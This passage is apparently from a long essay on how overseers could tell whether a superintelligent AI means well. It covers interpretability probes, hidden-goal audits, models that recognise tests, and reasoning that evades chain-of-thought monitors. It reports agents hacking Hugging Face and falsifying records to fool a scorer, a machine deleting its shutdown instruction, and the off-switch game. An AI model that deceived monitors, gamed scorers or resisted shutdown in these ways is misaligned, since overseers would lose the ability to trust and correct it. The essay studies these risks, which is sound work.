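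The researchers tested the readings by swapping patterns inside the model. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" was on the list just before it answered. They replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In a broader test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of J-lens patterns and a remainder. The first part held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

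Some of the unspoken words concern strategy. "Leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in safety tests even when the model's output did not make them explicit, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. But a word on the list shows what a model is processing, not its attitude to it. The lens also showed a model recognising that some search results contained hidden instructions meant to hijack it, which a careful assistant should notice. "Trick" could mean that a model is planning a trick or has spotted one. Researchers can try to settle this by removing the pattern and watching what the model then does.

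Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It mostly covers concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can express, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. When they suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model still spoke fluently and drew many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens is therefore better suited to finding a plan that requires complex reasoning than an automatic bad habit.

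### A reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway

Training a model to answer questions truthfully would be simpler, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this may not work. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In some, a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false picture of it. To predict that picture accurately, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere, and in this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

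The developers could add a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stayed truthful in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would answer the simple cases correctly. A *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe.

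| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief at the door | In the vault | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Thief tampers with the camera clumsily | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Thief tampers with it undetectably | Gone | "Gone" | "Safe" |

People can mark only the first two cases reliably, and the two reporters score the same on those. If people sometimes mark a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

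Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't directly check answers about it. An agent that gives its own best guess and one that predicts what the developers would accept can give the same answers to every question the developers can check.

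Training might still usually produce honest agents, even if it can't guarantee them, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine an agent's internals, such as probes. However, a probe trained on statements that people have labelled correctly can run into the same difficulty. In every example, what is true is also what people believe, so the probe may learn to detect either.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes of the models' internal activations usually recovered the right answer even when the output was wrong. By a standard measure, the best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful answers, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to build it. This is good evidence that a model's knowledge can differ from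 its output. But these models learned to give wrong answers through a little extra training, which may have left their original knowledge unusually easy to find.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about facts, such as where a diamond is, rather than about what the AI is trying to do. Honest answers would let an overseer reject a bad plan without learning the motive behind it. If the lion had an honest reporter for the person with the dart rifle, it could ask whether it would be alive next month, but the answer would be "yes" for both the surgeon and the trafficker. Asking whether it would be free would tell them apart, though the lion would still have to think of that question.

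### Concepts with no human counterpart

A direct translator works only if what the model knows can be expressed in human concepts. In the easiest version of the vault example, people think of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the model tracks what is at every point in space, so the translator only has to search those points for a diamond. Other concepts don't match so neatly. If a doctor from 1700 asked the staff of a modern hospital whether a treatment would restore the balance of a patient's humours, they could tell him whether the fever would go down, but they would have no true answer in his terms, even though they knew far more than he did.

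Questions about intent might fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital system learned in training to pursue some quantity that no human language has a word for, and this quantity has so far increased whenever patients recovered. If an overseer asked whether the system cared about patients, both "yes" and "no" would be misleading. A probe for caring might well give a positive reading, because it would find the nearest match. The J-lens can return only words in the model's vocabulary, so it would either miss such a goal or show a few loosely related words.

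Nobody has shown that a model's goals depend on concepts of this kind, but researchers could find signs of one. If they removed a pattern they couldn't name and the system began to treat patients differently, they would know that something they didn't understand was affecting its decisions. They still wouldn't know what the system wanted, but they would have a reason not to put it in charge of patients.

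Overseers could also ask about consequences in human terms, such as whether people would end up in pain, locked up or dead. People understand these outcomes, however unfamiliar the system's concepts are. An honest reporter could answer such questions even if the system's goal had no human name, though overseers might fail to ask about the one harm that mattered.

### Searching for a planted goal

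Researchers seldom know what goals a model has, which makes it hard to test a method of finding them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a goal they had chosen. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. According to one document, these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the flaws. It then exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

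Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden goal by examining internal features, trying unusual prompts and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. An overseer who has to judge a system from conversation is in much the same position.

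The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that practically described it. A goal that arose by accident would leave no such documents. Three successes out of three are also too few to establish how often a well-equipped team would succeed.

Suppose an audit detects a hostile goal three times in four and never reports one that isn't there. A clean result is then four times as likely from a benevolent system as from a hostile one, so even odds of benevolence become 4:1. Four independent clean audits would be needed to pass the 99:1 threshold in the earlier example. On these assumptions, a single positive result would be conclusive evidence of a hostile goal.

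Developers also judge models that have no planted goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

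This judgement about behaviour is useful to anyone deciding whether to let Astra edit their files. It is weaker evidence of intent, because a model may have learned only that breaking its limits led to lower scores. OpenAI is also assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result.

### When the model recognises the test

Developers can repeat a test and change one thing at a time. For example, they can give a model the same task twice and mention in only one version that nobody will read the records. If it cheats only in that version, they have evidence that it behaved well in the other because it thought someone might read them. The lion can't run this kind of comparison, and neither can most people who wonder about a colleague's honesty.

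Repeating a test is less useful for finding very rare behaviour (see the earlier figures for a pretender's slips). Test results are also weak evidence about real use if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92.

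In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of two models they had trained to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests that gave the models a chance to withhold or distort information, o3 did so 13 per cent of the time before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards, while o4-mini's rate fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made them less deceptive. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the figures don't show how much.

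A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting how often a model writes that it is being tested will miss some cases. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-lens readings during some evaluations. When they removed the corresponding internal patterns, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had concealed.

One objection is that removing a pattern might damage the model. A person who lost the ability to recognise fiction might call the police during a play, but that would not show how they behave in a real emergency. Researchers can partly answer this by removing unrelated patterns of the same size. If the model misbehaves only when the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" are removed, general damage is a less likely explanation.

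The hardest problem in judging a system that may be feigning benevolence is that overseers can't see what it would do with real power until they grant it. Interpretability could help if it can switch off the system's recognition that it is being tested. Overseers could then stage a situation in which the system appears to have real power. But they would need to find every internal sign of suspicion, and a more capable system might have more of them, or some that people have no words for.

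### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and an overseer can read it without special tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, used an AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose in tests of its abilities, and it also exposed many cases of cheating.

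A model's written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses the reasoning to do the task. A person adding up a long bill on paper can't easily leave out the sums. But the evidence is poor when the model can do the task without writing its reasoning down, just as someone who can add up the bill in their head may write down nothing, or something else.

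OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this evidence had become less reliable. It said Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. A more technical document released with the model, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI had long defended this kind of monitoring, and several of its researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile".

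OpenAI adds that most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to hide something, so they show that it can do so but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A complicated plan would still have to appear in the model's written reasoning. That is reassuring for now, but as models learn to do more without writing it down, more complicated plans could stay hidden.

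The drop also complicates OpenAI's judgement that Astra is better aligned. Suppose monitors caught 80 of Sol's 100 cases of misbehaviour, but only 40 cases for Astra. If they still catch 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. Such a large decline in detection is perhaps unlikely, since monitors also see actions, and a model can't hide a deleted file by leaving it out of its reasoning. But the number of warnings alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra misbehaves less or conceals more. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond their written reasoning.

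Design changes may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" processing, in which a model can pass its activations through the same layers several times. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models did all their reasoning in a form that people couldn't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

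### What did the agents at Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the motive. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

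In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to break into a program through one particular weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 of these messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

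The agents' earlier behaviour was an important clue. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to go on. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in a forbidden way. They spent days looking for a way to fool it, and that search led to the attack. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so someone who knew how the test worked but saw only the agents' actions would have found much of what they did senseless.

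The agents' written reasoning supported the same conclusion. The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. An agent could have several reasons, and 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping the other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer, but that nobody had time to check the classifications carefully.

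Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

It is less certain whether the agents meant to deceive people. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in falsifying records of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in places, though the investigators found only small and obvious trials. All the reasoning they saw about falsification concerned fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents also didn't seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning, which is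 one reason the investigators could learn so much from it.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to get information that would help the others, and described this as altruism. An observer who saw only those records might have judged them benevolent, but their concern for one another did not protect Hugging Face. The agents knew they were being tested and still behaved badly, because they cared about what they thought the test would reward. Knowing about a test makes a system look good only if it expects good behaviour to score well.

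METR acknowledges limits to how far its conclusions can be trusted. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also responsible for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

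They also couldn't run the model behind the other 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. So they couldn't do the most direct test of their conclusion, which was to repeat the episode but tell the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. A motive to fool the scorer should then have disappeared, while a wish to steal data should have remained. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

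The investigation therefore gives a fairly convincing account of what the agents were trying to do that week. It doesn't show what they would want with more power, which matters more for deciding whether to trust them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the most serious incidents more deeply, including how training produced the motives.

### From today's gap to a larger one

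Today's models mostly reason in recognisable English, have goals that people can understand, such as passing a test, and leave evidence that they could have hidden. Overseers can so often work out what a model is trying to do in a particular case, and sometimes find an aim it conceals. Overseers are much better at catching bad intent than at confirming good intent. Using the same methods on a superintelligence would require several further assumptions.

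Using audits of models with planted goals to judge whether we could detect a far more intelligent system's hidden goals assumes that those goals would resemble the planted ones. Researchers plant a goal using a known procedure, usually late in training, and the model may represent it more neatly than a goal that developed without being planted. Researchers can make the audits harder by planting goals more subtly, or by giving weaker auditors a stronger model and measuring how much more often they fail. They still won't know how closely the planted goals resemble natural ones.

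The system must also be unable to control what its overseers read. Models already have some control over their written reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues found that they also have some over their J-lens readings. When a model was told to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, its readings included "orange" and "lemon". Larger models were generally better at such tasks. Instructions to ignore a topic worked less well and left traces of it in the readings. If a system could keep a topic out of its readings completely, the lens would lose much of its value.

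If developers kept adjusting a model until readings of its internals looked reassuring, they might end up with one whose bad intentions no longer showed in the readings. But training can also produce reassuring readings that reflect a real improvement. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readings. Removing those words' patterns undid most of the improvement, so the patterns were affecting its behaviour.

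Even an accurate reading of a system's internals shows only what the system is processing at the time. A system planning a treacherous turn would not have to think about the plan while it scheduled operations. Overseers would have to get it to think about the plan by presenting what looked like a real opportunity, so they would again depend on the system not recognising the test.

Finally, there can be too much evidence for people to examine unaided. Three people could not review a week of activity by 1,200 agents on their own, and the AI that helped them produced over a thousand pages of analysis that they could only partly check. Overseers of a superintelligence would rely on such help far more, and would have to check the AI assistants too. They could use assistants from several developers, and plant known cases of deception in the records to see which assistants reported them.

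## Would knowing that the system means well be enough?

Even if these methods improved until overseers could be certain that a superintelligence was benevolent, its relationship with people might still resemble the surgeon's with the lion. She operates without the lion's consent and follows her own idea of what is good for it. Few people would object to her removing a snare. But managers of small fenced reserves in South Africa also give lionesses contraceptive implants, because too many lions would run out of prey. A vet who fits an implant may want the pride to thrive, but the lioness will go without cubs because of a plan she knows nothing about.

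*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes assistance from domination. Assisting people means supporting their ability to choose what matters in their own conception of a good life. Dominating them means using power over them to advance other goals, regardless of that conception. A benevolent superintelligence could fall between the two. It would aim for people's good, but it might override their view of that good with its own, which philosophers call *paternalism*.

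### Seven ways to serve an ant

Conitzer explores this problem by imagining that ants have aligned humans with their interests. He presents seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve the ants. *Alignment* here means that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, rather than what humans think is good for ants. He assumes that each method of alignment works as intended, so anything that goes wrong in the memoirs results from the method's aim.

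In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and they never develop science. When ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know why and keep building bridges for the survivors. An AI limited to familiar tasks would be just as little help against a disease that people did not yet understand.

The humans in the second memoir get satisfaction from killing anteaters, and the ants let them find their own ways of getting it. The humans end up farming anteaters, breeding them in vast numbers and dropping them beside ant colonies to spear them, though some of the anteaters eat many ants first. Developers take a similar risk when they give an AI a numerical reward and let it work out how to earn it. In most stories about *reward hacking*, where a system earns its reward in a way nobody wanted, people could have foreseen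 the problem, but Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the farms. If they understood the farms, they would rather have no humans at all.

Tighter rules prevent the farms but also keep the humans from using much of what they know to help the ants. In the third memoir, the humans may study anything in their spare time but may help only in the old ways. They identify a fungus that is destroying the colonies but aren't allowed to treat it. An AI could be limited like this if developers trained it to copy demonstrations or forbade it to act on theories that people can't understand. In the fourth memoir, the humans may give advice but not intervene. Conitzer compares this to "Scientist AI", a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that answers questions but does not act in the world. The humans can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection to them, so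 the fungus spreads.

In the fifth memoir, the humans may take any action that the ants can recognise, even if the ants can't grasp the reason for it. The humans lead infected ants away from the colony and keep healthy ones from following. They can't use an antifungal, which is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. An AI under the same rule could close a road or deliver food, but it could not use a treatment unlike anything people knew. The rule also protects the ants less than it seems to. Using only steps that look familiar to the ants, the humans might lead them towards an anteater to get the credit for rescuing them.

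In the sixth memoir, the ant hill and its surroundings are sacred, and the humans may change anything else. They fill Mars with laboratories, take over other planets and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes, in order to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is. The same approach to AI would permanently forbid the system from changing whatever people value most and leave it free everywhere else. The rule also keeps the ants from living on other planets, which they might have liked, because that would take a slightly different kind of ant hill.

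Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It can't ask them, so it interprets their behaviour. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. This resembles an approach associated with Stuart Russell, in which an AI is uncertain about human preferences and learns them from what people do. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own theory of what is good for them.

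Some of these failures are worse than others. The anteater farmers add a new harm, while the humans who only build bridges, give advice or lead sick ants away fail to save colonies that the fungus would have killed anyway. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for an AI that left many opportunities unused, provided they admitted what they were giving up. People also have a better chance than ants of learning what an antifungal is. They therefore lose less than ants do when a system is limited to actions its overseers understand, and the loss shrinks as they learn, except for any useful actions they can never understand.

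### Does the system have to solve philosophy first?

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be a "philosophy-complete" problem. He borrows the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. On this view, people would have to answer every sensible question in philosophy to align a superintelligence really well. For example, they might need to know whether anyone can learn from the outside what it is like to be somebody else.

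His main example is *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, a superintelligence could know more than people about ethics, just as the surgeon knows more than the lion about infection, and people would have some reason to defer to it. If moral realism is false, the system might still be better at foreseeing consequences and spotting contradictions, but there would be no moral facts for it to discover, so its basic values would differ from people's without being more correct.

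Moral realism alone would not make deference safe. The system would also have to want to do what is right, and what is right might not be good for humans. Conitzer asks whether people would accept the moral truth if it required humanity to die out gradually and leave the universe to a society of lizards. A system that acted on this truth might be perfectly moral, but it would not be benevolent towards people in the sense that matters to an overseer.

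Wood (2024), in *Superintelligence and ethics*, tells a story about an anthropologist named Eve, whose hosts sacrifice children every spring and tell her that this year she must offer her own son. Eve rejects their moral code and perhaps calls the police, over the protests of elders who are sure they know better. Wood then imagines a superintelligence that finds an instruction in its own program to let people switch it off, considers the instruction barbaric, and deletes it. Most readers will side with Eve, and the machine's reasoning has the same form as hers. People in the elders' position couldn't tell whether the instruction was really wrong or the machine was mistaken.

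We may not need a complete philosophy. Delivery companies manage without knowing the shortest possible route, and Conitzer hopes people could find similarly good partial answers, perhaps with help from less advanced AI or after a long period of reflection. But nobody knows how to measure how far an ethical theory is from the truth the way a driver can measure the length of a route.

Hospitals treat patients every day without settling whether moral realism is true. They can do this partly because they have rules about who decides.

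### Patients who cannot decide

Meaning well and knowing more do not replace consent. A competent adult can refuse treatment for reasons her doctors consider wrong. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may turn down a blood transfusion that would save her life, and in many countries a surgeon who gave it anyway, even with good intentions, would be committing an assault.

When patients are unconscious, have advanced dementia or otherwise cannot decide, someone else has to choose for them, usually by one of two rules. *Substituted judgement* means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and *best interests* means choosing what is best for the patient. If the Witness is unconscious and carries a card refusing blood, substituted judgement clearly forbids the transfusion, but a doctor following the best interests rule might still consider it.

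Substituted judgement is hard even for people who know the patient well. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives predicted what treatment a patient would want. The representatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. A superintelligence might do much better, since it could know far more about each person, but it would still rely on views that the person once had or could have had.

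American courts have ruled on patients who never had such views. Joseph Saikewicz was a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. In 1976 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed his doctors to withhold chemotherapy, and it later explained that it had tried to choose what he would have chosen. Among other things, it considered that he would suffer from the side effects without understanding why anyone was inflicting them. In 1981 New York's highest court refused to ask what John Storar, a man with a similar disability who had cancer, would have chosen, comparing the question to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

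The New York judges' point applies even more clearly to the lion, which has never had an opinion about surgery or any values from which a surgeon could infer one. A lion that understood anaesthetics might also have views on contraception, fences and being studied, so the surgeon could learn little about the actual lion from the choices of this imagined one.

The best-interests rule works better for the snare, because breathing, healing and freedom from pain are good for a lion on almost any account. It helps less with the contraceptive implant, or with moving an old lion to a zoo where it would live longer behind a fence. A vet and a ranger could each want the best for the animal and still disagree, because whoever applies the rule has to supply a standard of what is good.

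Substituted judgement has more to draw on with humans, because they have views about pain, death, freedom and family. These views apply to any option that someone can describe by its effects on such things. A system could reasonably infer that most people would want a cure for dementia even if nobody could understand how it worked. It would have more trouble with a procedure that copied a person's mind into a machine and destroyed the brain, because people disagree about whether the person would survive. People's past choices may provide no guidance about options they cannot conceive of.

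Medical law also shows that consent doesn't require complete understanding. In England and Wales, patients must be able to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a decision, including its likely consequences, and to communicate their choice, but they don't have to understand surgery. People could therefore consent to an action they don't understand if someone told them truthfully, in terms they understood, what it would do to them.

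If nobody could describe the consequences in human terms, people would lack the capacity to decide, and the medical rules would let the more knowledgeable party act in their best interests. Applying those rules to humanity as a whole would be dangerous. When a patient can't decide, relatives, other doctors and judges who understand the treatment can challenge the surgeon, but nobody could do that for humanity, except perhaps another superintelligence.

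### What people would want if they were wiser

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something like substituted judgement for the whole of humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his *volition* because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes strongly agreed.

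Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to them. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance, a person would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find their own volition incomprehensible, as the lion would find a wish for surgery. He thinks people helping a friend should stay at short distance, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering.

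He would let a superintelligence go further, but would give it less authority to act than to object. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. The system shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the predictions became too uncertain, it should call a programmer, pause or shut itself down. This asymmetry is sensible when doing nothing is safe. The lion's case is harder because the lion would try to escape suffocation but can't understand why its neck is being cut.

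There are several difficulties with the proposal:

- The wiser self may be a stranger. Yudkowsky imagines Fred coming from an isolated people and asks whether he would even recognise the man he might become after years of education. It is unclear why that man's wishes should bind the Fred who exists now.
- "Wiser" needs a definition. Fred might become one person after ten years in a laboratory and another after ten years in a monastery. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to settle how the system extrapolates them, but it still needs a starting point, which its designers would have to choose.
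- People might never agree. The system would then leave many questions open, which is cautious but could leave it with little to do.
- Only human wishes count. A lion would matter only as much as people, on reflection, wanted it to.

An overseer's biggest problem is checking the result. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the movement of its leaves. If an extrapolation is at long distance, meaning that people would find its answer incomprehensible, they couldn't tell a correct answer from the potted plant's. A benevolent system might report its conclusions honestly and still be wrong about what people would have wanted.

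### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton wants to build concern for people into the system itself. He told CNN in August 2026 that he doesn't expect humans to stay in control by outthinking AI (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported his view that any intelligent AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He therefore proposes giving AI "maternal instincts", because a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. In a talk in Toronto, he said that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*). He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

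Hinton also responds to the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own program and remove the instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his argument that a mother may long for sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that makes her get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good argument if the system is benevolent, since it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. But the argument leaves open how to give the system those goals or protect them from accidental changes. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Hinton as saying only that "most" such systems would keep the instinct, and he expects the caring ones to protect people from the rest.

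Futurism calls the theory strange, and biology gives some grounds for doubt. A mother's care depends on hormones, experience and help from others, and it can fail. A lioness may abandon her cubs when food is short. Hinton could reply that engineers need to copy only a mother's concern, not her biology, but then the existence of mothers is weak evidence that engineers can produce that concern. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) records that when someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he replied "Not really".

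Balogh has since tried the idea in a tiny simulated world, with the AI as the child. The AI earns rewards for its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water, and the water may be poisoned. A "mother" network teaches it to judge which actions would lead to harm and is then removed. The AI can choose only among the actions that pass this judgement. In one set of tests, systems with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after further learning. Rewards cannot outweigh a strict veto, but if care only scaled the AI's rewards up or down, a large enough reward for its own task could outweigh it.

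The experiment supports Hinton's claim that care can survive while a system keeps learning, at least in a world this simple. But Balogh has no general result showing that the system would choose to keep the mechanism, and Hinton's argument depends on that. The program also contains a fixed list of harms, such as poisoning someone or leaving a request for water unanswered until it is too late, and nobody in the simulation can disagree about what is good for them.

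Mothers and children often disagree about what is good for the child. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides whether to feed it or change it, and she may hold it still for a vaccination while it screams. The baby has a great deal of influence but no right to refuse. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He offers this as an advantage, but it is also the main drawback of his proposal.

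Good parents prepare their children to run their own lives. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, discusses Brian Christian's point that carers often go against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of their flourishing. On this view, the aim of such care is to help someone become able to decide what matters and act on it. An AI that always chose the best option for people would take away the practice they need to make such decisions themselves. Russell warns that they could end up as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

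It is unclear whether Hinton's version avoids this. According to a slide from his Toronto talk, the AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". Human parents can look forward to a child becoming their equal, but if the capability gap between people and the AI were permanent, people would never reach the stage at which a mother is supposed to stop making decisions for her child.

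### Is a kind master still a master?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are not free if someone else could interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI and concludes that a benevolent superintelligence would make humans unfree just by being too powerful to resist. He compares people in this position to the pets of kind owners, and thinks they would also behave like pets, trying to please the system in case its mood changed. He considers this a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence, whether or not anyone can make it friendly.

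Sparrow argues that permanently fixing the system's goals wouldn't solve the problem. It would also fix the system's idea of what is good for people, and people's own idea of it might change. A society that had programmed its views on family life or punishment into a machine too powerful to resist in 1700 would have found them hard to revise later.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason not to want even a perfectly good God to exist, which many would find hard to accept. Luck also compares two imaginary futures in which humans become decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In one, their AI can't act against their interests, and they go ahead. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is better, so Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone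 can still overrule us when that is right. He isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to overrule us.

The example is persuasive about protecting others, but it doesn't justify paternalism. The aliens have not agreed to be destroyed, so stopping the attack enforces a limit on freedom that most people already accept. Forcing an operation on a competent adult who has refused it is different because she bears the consequences herself. Luck's other example, the power of parents over children, does involve acting for someone's own good, but he accepts that it may not extend to adults.

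### Keeping the right to refuse

A benevolent system may have no reason of its own to let people refuse. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in a 2017 model called the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to carry out a plan or let a human stop it.

Suppose a system thinks that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of making people's lives better by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of making them worse by 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2 units on average. If people have a veto and judge such plans correctly 70 per cent of the time, there is a 42 per cent chance that the plan is good and they allow it, and a 12 per cent chance that it is bad and they allow it. The average is then 4.2 − 1.2, or 3 units, so the system does better by leaving them the veto. But if it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 units, compared with 6.5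 with the veto.

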